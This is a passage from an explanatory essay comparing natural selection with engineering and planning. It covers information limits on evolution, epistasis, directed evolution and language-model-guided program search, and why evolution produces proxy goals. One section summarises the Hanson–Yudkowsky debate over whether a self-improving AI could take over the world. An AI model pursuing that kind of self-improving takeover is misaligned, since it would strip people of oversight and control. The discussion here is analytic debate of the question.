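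MacKay counts good sites, while Watkins's stricter measure counts the information they carry. By that measure, the first generation's gain of 4,000 good sites is worth only about half a bit, because each site has become only slightly more likely to be good. But the information grows with the square of the gain, so after 100 generations at the same pace it would reach about 4,600 bits. Worden's limit of one bit per generation allows only 100, so the populations in MacKay's model break it even by the stricter measure.

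Worden therefore attacks the model's assumption that fitness is additive, meaning that each good site helps by the same amount whatever the other sites are. He says this is too unrealistic to apply to any living species, and that fitness is more like a product than a sum. A protein works only if it folds into the right shape, and the shape depends on the whole sequence. The Krebs cycle, a loop of chemical reactions that releases energy in cells, needs all its enzymes. If one is missing, better versions of the others don't help.

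Treating fitness as a product is not much of a problem for MacKay by itself. If every good site multiplied fitness by 1.01, the same half of the population would survive and his results would be unchanged. Worden's point about proteins is more serious, because a change that helps in one protein sequence can be harmful in another.

Plant and animal breeders, however, get results that look a lot like MacKay's. In *The “New Synthesis”*, the evolutionary biologist Nicholas Barton (2022) reports that artificial selection on almost any trait produces a steady response for at least hundreds of generations, if the population is large enough. Most of the response comes from recombining existing variation. So many small genetic effects do seem to roughly add up, at least for a while. Barton doubts that this simple picture holds over evolutionary time.

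Worden's fish example also has a weakness, because each stage waits for the one before. If the ten stages were useful separately, a sexual population could spread all ten at once and finish in about 130 generations. Sex could thus speed up the spread of new traits, although Worden wrote that he could think of no way for it to do so. The dispute is therefore largely about how often one improvement is useless without another.

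### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that holds for several standard models of evolution, with or without sex, and however genes interact:

ΔD ≤ k × N × ⟨C⟩

- D is the information that selection has put into the population, in bits. It measures how far the probabilities of the population's possible genetic states differ from what they would be under mutation and chance alone. ΔD is the gain in one generation.
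- N is now the size of the population.
- k is 1 for asexual reproduction. It is 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents.
- C is the *cost of selection*, a measure of how much fitness varies within the population. The angle brackets mean an average over the states the population might be in.

The cost has its own formula:

C = Σ x<sub>g</sub> · w<sub>g</sub> · log<sub>2</sub>(w<sub>g</sub>)

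Here x<sub>g</sub> is the share of the population with genotype g, and w<sub>g</sub> is that genotype's fitness divided by the population's average. If half the population fails to breed and the other half has twice the average number of offspring, C is exactly 1 bit. If only one in eight breeds, as in the family of 16, C is 3 bits. So the older figures are values of C. Kimura and Worden had concluded that a species cannot gain more information than C, but the new limit is kN times higher.

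As a more realistic example, suppose half the animals in a population have 20% more offspring than average and the other half have 20% fewer:

C = 0.5 × 1.2 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.2) + 0.5 × 0.8 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.8) ≈ 0.03 bits

In a sexual population of 10,000, the limit is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that adds up to 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. Hledík and colleagues use the same population size and cost, and think it unlikely that our ancestors gained information at close to this rate. Selection was probably strong at some sites, which is inefficient, and it may have changed direction and undone earlier gains.

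Surprisingly, N appears in the formula even though a larger population doesn't give anyone more children. Barton explains that each birth or death carries some independent information about which genes are better, and free recombination lets selection use it. The possible gain therefore rises in proportion to N in sexual populations. In asexual populations it rises only with the logarithm of N, so a population a thousand times larger gains only a little more.

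A population can come close to the limit only if selection is weak at each site and spread over many sites. Suppose instead that one animal in 10,000 has a new gene and a breeder lets only that animal reproduce. The gene takes over in one generation. Without selection, its chance of taking over would have been one in 10,000, so the population has gained about 13 bits, but C is also about 13 bits. Weak selection can gain up to N bits for each bit of C. Strong selection gains less because most of it goes into making the gene spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result.

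Weak selection is also the most efficient way to maintain information. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites each, where selection very slightly favoured one version at every site. Each site held at most about 0.09 bits, so the favoured version was far from certain to be present at any given site. Together the sites held 88 bits, and maintaining them took only 0.0012 bits per generation.

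For sites that evolve independently, they find that weak selection can maintain up to about N/m bits per bit of cost, where N is the population size and m is the error rate, while strong selection can maintain only about 0.69/m. For a population of 10,000 with the human error rate, these limits are a trillion bits and 69 million bits. A population far smaller than Watkins's 25 million could therefore maintain more information than its genome can hold. But real genes do not evolve independently, and nobody has yet proved a general limit on how much information selection can maintain.

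### When genes depend on one another

*Epistasis* means that the effect of a change at one site in the genome depends on what is at other sites. It can stop improvement by trapping a population at a *local optimum*, a genome that every single change would make worse. A much better genome may exist, but the population cannot reach it through single changes that are each beneficial. An engineer can avoid this problem by changing several parts of a design on paper before building anything.

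Peck and Waxman show how large the effect can be using the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. All members of a population start with the same random genome. Helpful mutations then spread to everyone and harmful ones die out, until the population reaches a local optimum.

Take a genome of 5 million sites, about right for a bacterium. Without epistasis, the starting genome has the wrong letter at about three sites in four, and selection eventually corrects them all, which takes around 3.75 million changes. With maximal epistasis, where every site affects every other, the expected number of beneficial changes for L sites is about:

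ln(3L − 1)

Each site has three alternative letters, so a sequence of L sites has 3L possible single changes. With 5 million sites, the population stops improving after about 17 changes, when only one site in 300,000 is different.

The number is so small because, under maximal epistasis, any single change gives the genome an essentially random fitness, unrelated to the old one. Improving the genome is then like setting records. If you draw 15 million random numbers one after another, only about 17 of them will be the highest so far. The first few records come quickly, but each one makes the next harder to set.

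At the end, all 5 million sites look essential, since changing any of them would do harm. Counting essential sites would credit selection with 10 million bits, although it changed almost none of those sites. Likewise, the 49 megabytes in the human genome are a fair test of Yudkowsky's ceiling, which concerned how much DNA selection can protect, but they don't measure how much information selection created.

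Real organisms lie between these extremes. Peck and Waxman describe epistasis as ubiquitous, but if it were maximal, breeders could not keep improving a trait for hundreds of generations. Barton also argues that weak selection on many variants helps populations find good combinations without getting trapped at local optima.

### What is slow in every model

Natural selection requires differences in fitness. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2023) derives a new bound from an older one. Under the older bound, the average of any trait cannot change faster than the trait's standard deviation multiplied by that of fitness. If the standard deviation in a wolf population is 2 cm for leg length and 20% for fitness, average leg length can change by at most 0.4 cm per generation. Reaching that limit would require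 leg length to account for all the differences in fitness.

A single modest improvement also takes many generations to spread. The long-legged wolves took about fifty generations to become the great majority, and with an advantage of 1% instead of 10% they would have needed more than four hundred. Recombination lets many such improvements spread at the same time, but it doesn't make any of them spread much faster. Selection also can't favour an improvement until it exists, and Worden is right that waiting for a useful mutation only adds to the time.

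The claim that a species can gain only one bit per generation is roughly right for asexual populations of moderate size, and it may be close for organs whose parts are useless on their own, but it does not hold in every model. The mathematics therefore no longer shows that selection stopped adding complexity hundreds of millions of years ago.

Even after withdrawing his calculation, Yudkowsky still thought natural selection could add information only slowly, because nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation and dogs seem no more complex than dinosaurs. Dai replied that helpful mutations might be rare. Either explanation fits what biologists observe. A programmer who fixes a fault in an afternoon has certainly fixed it faster than selection would, but thousands of slight improvements may be spreading through a sexually reproducing population at the same time, and nobody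 knows how much they add up to.

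## What can a planning mind do that natural selection cannot, and where does evolution do better?

In mammals, the left recurrent laryngeal nerve, which carries signals from the brain to the larynx, runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the aorta and comes back up. In a giraffe this detour takes about four metres of nerve, although the larynx is close to the brain. Our fish ancestors had no necks, and their version of the nerve took a short path past an artery to the gills. As necks grew longer, lengthening the nerve a little was always a smaller change than rerouting it.

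An engineer would disconnect the nerve and run it straight to the larynx. Natural selection can't do this in stages, because the animals in between would have a severed nerve. (Shortcuts do occasionally happen by accident. About one person in a hundred or fewer has a direct nerve on the right-hand side, because the artery it usually loops under developed somewhere else. The misplaced artery sometimes presses on the gullet.)

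The nerve's route is a local optimum, and the odds of escaping one by luck can be tiny. Suppose a better organ requires three particular DNA changes, and having only one or two of them is harmful. An engineer could make all three in one revision, but evolution would need them to arise together by chance. At the human error rate, a given base changes to another particular base about once in 300 million copies, so all three changes turn up together in about one birth in 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A population with 10,000 births per generation would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> generations to produce one.

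Evolution does not strictly need every step to bring an advantage. A harmless change can spread by luck, and a later change can make it useful. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene, which leaves one copy free to change while the other keeps doing its job. A part can also evolve for one use and later serve another. Selection could not favour feathers for their future use in flight, but dinosaurs had them long before any of them flew, probably for warmth or display.

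The Wright brothers spent four years on gliders and experiments because they expected to end up with a powered aircraft. In 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings in it, so a bad wing wasted some sheet metal instead of causing a crash. They realised that a propeller is a wing travelling in a circle, and used their wing data to design one. Selection has no equivalent of this last step. Bats could not draw on the genes that build good wings in birds, so their wings had to evolve separately.

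Freely rotating parts have evolved, but only a few times that biologists know of. Bacteria swim by turning a corkscrew-shaped filament with a rotary motor, and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, evolved a rotating filament of their own. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel, also has a rotor. Many clams have a loose rod in the stomach that tiny hairs turn to stir their food. People often give the wheel as an example of something engineers can make and evolution can't, and no known animal rolls on wheels and axles. One reason may be that blood vessels and nerves would twist at the axle. But wheels are also not much use without roads, so their absence is only weak evidence that selection couldn't produce them.

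Selection also very rarely improves its own method of searching, whereas the Wrights took only a few weeks to build a better way to test wings. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) lists sex, cells and DNA as exceptions, and notes that biologists divide the history of life around them. He thinks a good programmer would come up with ideas of this sort in the first ten minutes, but this understates the value of sex, which greatly increases the number of improvements a population can make at the same time.

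### Comparing evolved and engineered designs

Flight allows a fairly direct comparison of evolved and engineered designs. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines, first by how far each can move a kilogram on one joule of energy. The wandering albatross manages between 1.4 and 3 metres, two to eight times as far as the best machine, a Boeing 747. The study also compares how far each can fly on a given amount of energy, regardless of weight. The monarch butterfly flies 3,000 to 20,000 times as far as the best machine on this measure, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. Katja Grace, who edited the study, wrote in *flights of wonder* (2020) that "Evolution mostly won", and that a monarch can probably fly at least 100 km on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry.

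In 2022, AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, which reversed the result on the first measure. The Zephyr scored 112, about fifty times the albatross's score. On the second measure, the butterfly still led, but its lead fell to a factor of about 200.

But the Zephyr's figures are much too high. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 km the drone flew in 26 days by the energy in a single battery charge, but the drone recharges from the sun every day. If it used one full charge each night and the same amount of solar energy each day, its score would be about 2.1, roughly level with the albatross. The albatross also gets energy from the wind, which AI Impacts didn't count either, so the most we can conclude on the first measure is roughly a draw. With the same correction to the Zephyr's energy use, the butterfly would again be thousands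 of times ahead on the second measure.

The second measure favours anything very light, and a monarch butterfly weighs about half a gram. AI Impacts acknowledges that neither the animals nor the machines were built to do well on these measures alone. An albatross also has to find food and raise chicks, while a 747 has to carry hundreds of people across the Atlantic in about seven hours, which albatrosses could not do.

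Comparisons of evolution and engineering on other problems give mixed results. The figures below are rough, especially the one for the brain.

| Task | Evolved | Engineered | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the energy in sunlight | Most crops: about 1% | Solar panels: about 20% | Engineers, by about 20 times |
| Repaying the energy it took to build | Fastest-growing water plants: half a day | Solar panels: about a year | Evolution, by about 700 times |
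| Cleaning the blood | Two kidneys: about 6 watts | Dialysis: about 170 watts, averaged over the week | Evolution, by about 30 times |
| Lifting, relative to own weight | Human arm: 5 times its weight | A common industrial robot arm: a quarter of its weight | Evolution, by 20 times |
| Calculations per second, per watt | Human brain: 5 to 50 trillion | Nvidia's H100 chip (2022): about 1.4 trillion | Evolution, by 4 to 35 times |

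Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy used comparisons of this kind, which typically put engineers a hundred to a thousand times behind evolution. Some of those gaps were too large. The estimate for kidneys assumed that they use energy in proportion to their weight, which gives half a watt, but kidneys are among the organs that use the most energy for their weight. The estimate for solar panels treated their whole price, including wages and profit, as spending on electricity, and so found that a panel takes about eleven years to generate the energy used to make it.

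Partly on this basis, Cotra assumed that an artificial mind would need about ten times as much computation as a human brain. This reasoning requires the gap to be similar across fields. It might be, if both processes are far from the best possible designs and one searches better than the other. But the gaps in the table range from 700 times in evolution's favour to 20 times in the engineers', so they are a poor guide to how well engineers will do in a new field.

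The evidence on speed of improvement is much clearer. On AI Impacts' first measure, the Wright Flyer of 1903 scored about 0.04 and the Boeing 747-400, which entered service in 1989, about 0.6. Engineers improved the score about fifteenfold in 86 years. Birds have been flying for about 150 million years, so the albatross's present lead is weak evidence of where engineers would be after even a thousandth of that time.

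### When nobody understands the problem

Planning depends on a model of how the thing works, and for decades nobody had a good one for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually hundreds of them, that folds into a shape, and nobody could reliably predict how changing the chain would change what the protein does. The chemist Frances Arnold therefore used selection instead. In the early 1990s she wanted subtilisin, an enzyme that breaks down other proteins, to work in a solvent that normally disables it. She made random mutations in its gene, put the mutated genes into bacteria, tested the enzymes they made, and started again from the best. After three rounds she had an enzyme that worked 256 times better in the solvent than the original. No one could have worked out in advance what its ten mutations would do together.

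This method, *directed evolution*, keeps nature's blind variation but lets a person choose the selection criterion. It also removes some of the waste, since the chemist can test the enzyme without waiting for a whole animal to live and breed. It is evidence of evolution's generality, because it works on problems that people don't understand, so long as they can test the results.

Designers have since caught up in some areas. In 2003 the biochemist David Baker and his colleagues designed Top7, a protein with a fold unknown in nature. In 2008 Baker and others designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a reaction that no known natural enzyme catalysed. The enzymes worked, but weakly. Random mutation and selection in the laboratory then made one of them more than 200 times as efficient. The designers had found a starting point that evolution had not, but blind search was better at refining it.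 By 2025, Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute could design a Kemp enzyme about as good as typical natural enzymes without any rounds of mutation, though they assembled its backbone from fragments of natural proteins.

Also in 2025, Thomas Hayes and colleagues at the company EvolutionaryScale published results from ESM3, a language model they trained on billions of protein sequences. They used it to generate new fluorescent proteins. The most interesting one from the first round was about fifty times dimmer than natural ones. They had the model start again from that protein, and the second round produced one of roughly natural brightness. Its sequence was only 58% identical to the nearest known fluorescent protein. Hayes and colleagues estimated that natural evolution would take 500 million years to produce that much difference.

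The 500-million-year figure comes from how long natural fluorescent proteins took to become that different from one another, and they were not evolving towards any particular sequence. A population under strong selection for a new protein might evolve it sooner, or never. ESM3 also learned which sequences are likely to fold and function from proteins that selection had already tested in living things. It is evidence that a model can search very quickly after evolution has supplied the examples, but not of how well designers would do without them.

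### Mutations from a language model

Computer scientists have been evolving programs for decades by making random edits and keeping the versions that score best. Most random edits break a program, for the same reason that most large mutations harm an animal. In 2022, Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the random edits with edits from a language model trained on computer code. They still used selection, keeping a program only if it did well when run.

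One of their tests measured this benefit by putting bugs into a short program and counting how often a single round of editing fixed it. As they added bugs, random editing soon became almost useless, because it had to hit on several corrections at once. The language model's success rate fell much more slowly, because it had been trained on a great deal of working code and could often make several related changes together. An engineer has the same advantage over selection when a design needs three changes at once.

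Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the idea to open problems in mathematics and computing. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known general method had needed 49 since 1969. In other tests, the results were worse when its developers removed the evolution and had the language model work from the same starting program every time, and also when they used only a smaller, weaker language model. So both good proposals and building on earlier successful programs improved the results.

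Better proposals mainly reduce the number of trials needed. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported in September 2025 that its system, ShinkaEvolve, had matched or beaten the best known result for packing 26 circles into a square after trying only about 150 programs. Random edits would typically need far more. These systems still run and score every candidate, because language models often propose changes that look sensible but don't work. They also need someone to supply a reliable way to score candidates, which is easy for packing circles and much harder for writing a good novel.

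### The case for evolution

Evolution tests its candidates in the real world, so it can exploit effects that nobody knows about. In the 1990s the researcher Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a small area of a programmable chip so that it could tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit worked, but a few of its components were not wired to the rest. When he disabled them, the circuit stopped working properly. They were apparently influencing the others through some physical effect that a human designer would have tried to avoid. Because the circuit relied on such effects, it worked less well on other parts of the same chip and at different temperatures.

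Natural selection also runs an enormous number of trials at once. Earth has roughly 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria, and each division is a chance to try a new mutation. Cotra's report estimated that nervous systems performed about 10<sup>41</sup> operations between the first animals with neurons and the first humans. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) worked instead from the energy available to living things and put the upper limit at 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need more than 600 trillion years to reach even the lower figure.

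These trials took a great many organisms and a lot of time, but they produced bodies that heal and copy themselves, which no factory does. Most importantly, they produced the human brain, so every success of engineering is indirectly a success of natural selection. Someone might reasonably conclude that engineers can't be more powerful than the process that made them.

The human brain is very good evidence of what evolution can produce, but not of whether evolution is quick or efficient. A process can make something that outdoes it, and programmers have written chess programs that beat every programmer alive. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection started by accident, whereas human brains are the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so it would be surprising if brains were not better at designing things. He finds it remarkable that evolution works at all. If we counted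 the evolution of engineers' brains as part of the work of designing every bridge, engineers could never do it with less work than evolution, but that is an odd way to measure the work of designing a bridge.

Engineers working on artificial minds also have help that evolution didn't have, because they can study brains and train their systems on what people have written. Like the ESM3 protein, an artificial mind made this way would not test what engineers can do from scratch.

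### Did individual minds do the work?

In 1854 Isaac Strain, a US Navy lieutenant, led an expedition across the Darien region of Panama. His men were motivated and cooperative and began with plenty of supplies, but when these ran out they couldn't feed themselves in a forest where monkeys did fine and the local Cuna people had prospered for centuries. They didn't know how to make the right fishhooks or canoes, or which fruits and seeds were safe. Intelligence alone was not enough to work out in a few months what the Cuna had learned over many generations.

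In *What Makes Us Smart*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2023) argues from cases like this that human brilliance comes mostly from sharing information in communities over generations, rather than from raw brainpower. Larger and better-connected groups invent things faster. If he is right, a process rather like natural selection may have produced much of what the Wrights and other inventors started from. People try small variations on a bow or a canoe, often for no good reason, and others copy whatever works.

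In a 2019 experiment described in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested whether people could improve a technology without understanding it. They built a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track and had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. French students had five attempts each to make it roll faster by moving the weights. The students were arranged in fourteen chains of five, and each one after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their scores. The first students' final wheels averaged 124 metres an hour and the fifth students' averaged 146, when the maximum possible was about 154.

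After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students in the chains scored 4.6 on average and the fifth scored 4.5. The wheels had improved a lot, but the last students understood them no better than the first.

In another fourteen chains, the students could also pass on a written theory, and the wheels improved about as much as before. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass starts. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those whose theory covered one factor understood that factor better than other students did, but understood the other worse. They mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to discover what it left out. A planner with a bad model can therefore search less widely than someone with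 no model.

However, the students tended to put the weights where they would help the wheel start rolling, so they were not changing it blindly. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin told Scientific American that "learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques". Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part, but one of them, Robert Boyd, still thinks the evidence on the whole favours culture.

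*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a partial replication in which understanding rose along with speed, unlike in the original experiment. The replication used a rebuilt apparatus with a steel axle, two longer tests of understanding with 24 questions each, and a control group who never used the wheel. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) reports a further experiment and argues that people work out for themselves how a tool functions rather than simply copying it, which leads different people towards the same good design.

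The original ten-question test may have been too crude to detect what the students learned. But even if they did learn something, that wouldn't show that their understanding caused the improvement, since anyone who sees more good wheels might pick up some physics. The students' attempts look to me most like the language model's edits. They were far better than random, but the students still had to roll each wheel down the track to find out whether it worked.

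### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson made a related objection in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another so quickly that it dominates most of the economy. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, years ahead of almost everyone else. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

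Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why one AI, or a small team of them, should be able to take over the world through self-improvement if a company like UberTool couldn't.

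Yudkowsky replied that the important difference is how quickly a competitor's output makes that competitor more capable. The computer mouse saved Engelbart some time but didn't improve his brain. The human brain has stayed much the same while inventions have accumulated, just as natural selection has stayed much the same while animals have grown more complicated. An AI that could redesign itself would be improving its own ability to invent.

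Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what chimpanzees show. In *AIFoom Debate*, Bound_up (2016), a LessWrong reader, reports that Yudkowsky infers from the only five million years between chimps and humans that a small change to a brain can enormously increase what it can do, while Hanson infers that the brain is only part of the difference and culture is much of the rest. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* puts the chance that some simple change would make chimps much better at accumulating culture at about even. If there is such a change, both men could be partly right, because a small change to the brain would have mattered mostly by letting culture build up.

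Yudkowsky himself provides some of the best evidence for Hanson's side when he observes that we have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. A redesigned brain therefore can't explain how people got from the plough to the 747. But culture can't be the whole explanation, since chimps raised in human homes have learned some signs and skills but have never learned engineering.

A single brain learns very fast. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that it makes about two updates per second, or 1.2 billion in a human generation. But little of what a person learns outlives them unless other people pick it up, so it is still the engineering tradition that outdoes selection, rather than any one engineer. Hanson's question remains open because nobody has established how much of that tradition a single AI would need, or could replace.

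## Why would selection build minds that want something other than fitness?

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, by the economists Rayo and Robson (2012), asks why evolution made people want food, warmth and prestige for their own sake, instead of making them care only about reproduction, like Yudkowsky's imaginary creature. The answer seems to be that, for most of history, an animal with that single goal would have left fewer descendants than one that simply liked food, even though the single goal might seem the simplest design for an animal that can plan.

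### Organisms as adaptation-executers

Yudkowsky took the phrase "adaptation-executer" from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) point out in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that selection cannot adjust what one animal does in one situation. It only makes some inherited mechanisms more common than others, according to how well they worked on average in the past. The mechanisms respond to cues, such as a sweet taste or a drop in temperature, and they keep responding even if this no longer helps the animal reproduce.

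Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They think a biologist should ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism matched our hunter-gatherer ancestors' need for salt and their chances of finding any. They think it is a mistake to ask how the salt will increase Susan's fitness. They accept that some evolved mechanisms pursue goals, but they expect goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant".

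Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that an animal's design depends entirely on past conditions. Its behaviour still suits the present only where the present happens to resemble the past in the ways that matter. Many biologists at the time instead saw animals as trying to maximise their fitness in whatever circumstances they faced. Tooby and Cosmides quote the primatologist Robin Dunbar, who traced the variety of social systems within a species to a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

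In a stable environment the two views predict much the same behaviour, so biologists can often predict what an animal will do by assuming that it wants descendants. But if the environment changes, an animal that wanted descendants would drop a habit once it could tell that the habit was leaving it with fewer of them, while an adaptation-executer would carry on. If the adaptation-executer has no expectations about fitness, saying that it still maximises fitness according to out-of-date expectations is only another way of describing what it does.

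### Offspring are too few and too late to learn from

An animal would struggle to learn what to want by noticing which of its habits led to more young, because young are few, they arrive long after the behaviour that produced them, and luck accounts for much of the difference in how many each animal has. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. A person who learned only from births would get no reward from about 49 encounters in 50, and the reward from the other would come nine months later.

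The effect of food is even harder to detect. Suppose a better diet raises the average number of surviving offspring from 2 to 2.2, and that family sizes vary about as much as random counts do. An animal would need to live about 400 lives on each diet before the difference was twice the usual error from luck. Selection can act on differences this small because it works on thousands of animals over many generations. No single wolf could have discovered the advantage of longer legs, which was also 10%.

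Robson made this argument in a 2001 paper, which Samuelson and Swinkels summarise. The agents in his model have to learn from experience which foods are most useful where they live. They have too small a sample to learn from if they value only descendants, but they learn faster if they also value particular nutrients, because they then get a result after every meal.

### A constructed example: the taste for sweetness

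The figures in this example are invented. Two animals repeatedly choose between two foods, one of which is better for survival and reproduction. One animal likes sweetness. The other has no tastes and tries to learn which food is better from the number of offspring it has. The table shows the share of choices in which each animal picks the better food.

| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
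| Likes sweetness | 90% | 40% |
| Learns from its own offspring | About 50% | About 50% |

In the old environment, ripe fruit is the sweetest food available, so the sweet-toothed animal picks the better food at 900 of 1,000 meals. The learner gets too little information to do better than chance and picks the better food at about 500, so selection favours the sweet tooth.

In the new environment the sweetest food available is confectionery, and the same taste for sweetness now leads the animal to pick the better food less than half the time. The animal is still good at finding sweet food, but sweet food is now usually the worse choice, so an animal that had lost its sense of taste would do better.

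The learner also does better here, but its kind probably died out long ago. If a good choice is worth the same in both environments, the sweet tooth is better overall unless more than 80% of meals take place in the new one:

0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.4 × f = 0.5, so f = 0.8

Here f is the share of meals eaten in the new environment. If the change is recent, selection has had almost no chance to act on the results, so f is effectively close to zero for the purposes of selection.

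Real taste buds have a similar weakness. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make an animal want more of whatever it has just eaten. The sensor detects sugar, but it doesn't react when bread lacks nutrients that our ancestors got from leaves and nuts.

### Wants that make up for poor understanding

An animal that understood nutrition could do better than both of these, perhaps picking the better food 95% of the time in either environment. Samuelson and Swinkels use a simple model to work out when such an animal would need any goal besides reproduction.

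An agent in the model can accept or reject an option, such as a piece of food that it would be risky to get. If it accepts, it survives long enough to reproduce with probability p, and if it rejects the option, with probability q. It has only rough signals of both probabilities, and it must turn them into estimates using the same rule for each. Selection determines how much the agent values success and how much it values the act of eating. With the value of success fixed at 1, the agent eats if:

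y + δ > 0

Here y is the value of eating for its own sake, and δ is the agent's estimate of p − q. To maximise its chance of success, the agent should eat whenever the true value of p − q is above zero. If its estimates are flawless, the best y is therefore zero, and the agent should want only reproductive success. Otherwise, the best y is almost always nonzero. The agent should like eating if it tends to underestimate the benefit in close cases, and dislike eating if it tends to overestimate it.

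Suppose the agent always underestimates the benefit of eating by 5 percentage points, because it has never lived through a famine and doesn't allow for one. Setting y at 0.05 corrects the error exactly. An agent that likes food then makes the same choices as one that understands famines. If famines stop for good, its estimates become accurate, but it still enjoys eating, so it will eat even when eating lowers its chance of success by up to 5 points.

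Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much harder for selection to improve an agent's beliefs than to shape its desires. Mutations easily make some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and selection will keep whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does in the body would take far more trial and error. A liking is needed only where understanding falls short, so an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship.

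The model also explains why a steak is harder to resist when it is on the table. Our ancestors could learn much about whether a particular hunting trip was dangerous, but they could learn little from several years of plenty about whether there would be a famine next year. They therefore did better if they trusted their own judgement about hunting, but not about leaving food that was already in front of them. A craving that gets stronger when food is within reach leaves the hunting decision to their judgement and pushes them to eat the food in front of them. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, suggest that selection may even have separated how much people want things from how much they enjoy them, since people routinely overestimate the enjoyment.

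Samuelson and Swinkels stress that such cravings were useful in the environment where they evolved. A change of environment can make a proxy goal harmful, but selection can favour proxy goals even when the environment stays the same.

Rayo and Robson reach a similar result by dividing up the relevant information. A long evolutionary history has in effect established what stays the same, for example that fatty food is a good source of energy. The individual knows about local conditions, such as where the prey is today. If individuals knew both, it would be enough for them to care about offspring. If they know only the local conditions, then under certain assumptions they will still make the best choice if their utility has this form:

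utility = offspring + a bonus that depends on the action

The bonus substitutes for information the individual lacks. For example, people cannot tell directly whether a potential mate's immune system is compatible with their own, but compatible mates appear to smell better to them.

The agents in both economic models still value reproduction, along with other things. The models explain well why an animal would like food, but they don't explain why most animals have no concept of fitness.

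### A weak planner can do better with a different goal

Computer scientists have tested whether an agent always does best by pursuing what its designer wants. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. Designers usually reward an agent for whatever they want it to achieve. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They judged each agent by a fitness score, gave it some reward to pursue, and searched for the reward that led to the highest fitness:

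best reward = the reward that maximises average fitness across environments

Fitness was one of the candidate rewards, so by definition the best reward could not do worse than fitness. The experiments tested whether it did better, and by how much.

In one of them, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, made up of three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm, at the end of one corridor, and the bird could not see it without being on the same square. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness was the number of worms it ate. These are the averages over 200 simulated environments:

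| What the bird pursued | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating worms | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| The best reward found | 408.7 |

The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird had not done recently in that position. A bird with this reward mostly wanted novelty, yet it ate nearly 400 times as many worms as a bird rewarded only for eating.

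The worm-loving bird did so badly because it planned with a model that ignored which corridors it had just checked. It had built the model from experience, on the assumption that its current observations told it everything relevant. After its first meal, it expected to find food where it had found it before, which was the one place the next worm could not be, so it got stuck and usually never ate again. Giving the bird a taste for novelty kept it moving from corridor to corridor, even though its model was no better.

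Singh and colleagues added the novelty reward because they suspected it would help, and they chose a planning method that didn't suit the task. A bird that remembered where it had been could have checked the other corridors in turn without needing a novelty reward. The best reward still included eating, because otherwise the bird would have eaten only by accident. So the experiment is good evidence that the best goal for a limited agent can be very different from its score, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

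In another of their experiments, feedback came late. The agents lived for 20,000 steps and could find no food in the first half of their lives. In the second half, food appeared inside closed boxes. The researchers tried 54,000 rewards, and the best one made opening boxes slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward played with the boxes early in life and were ready to exploit them when the food came. Singh and colleagues think that evolution made play and exploration enjoyable for a similar reason.

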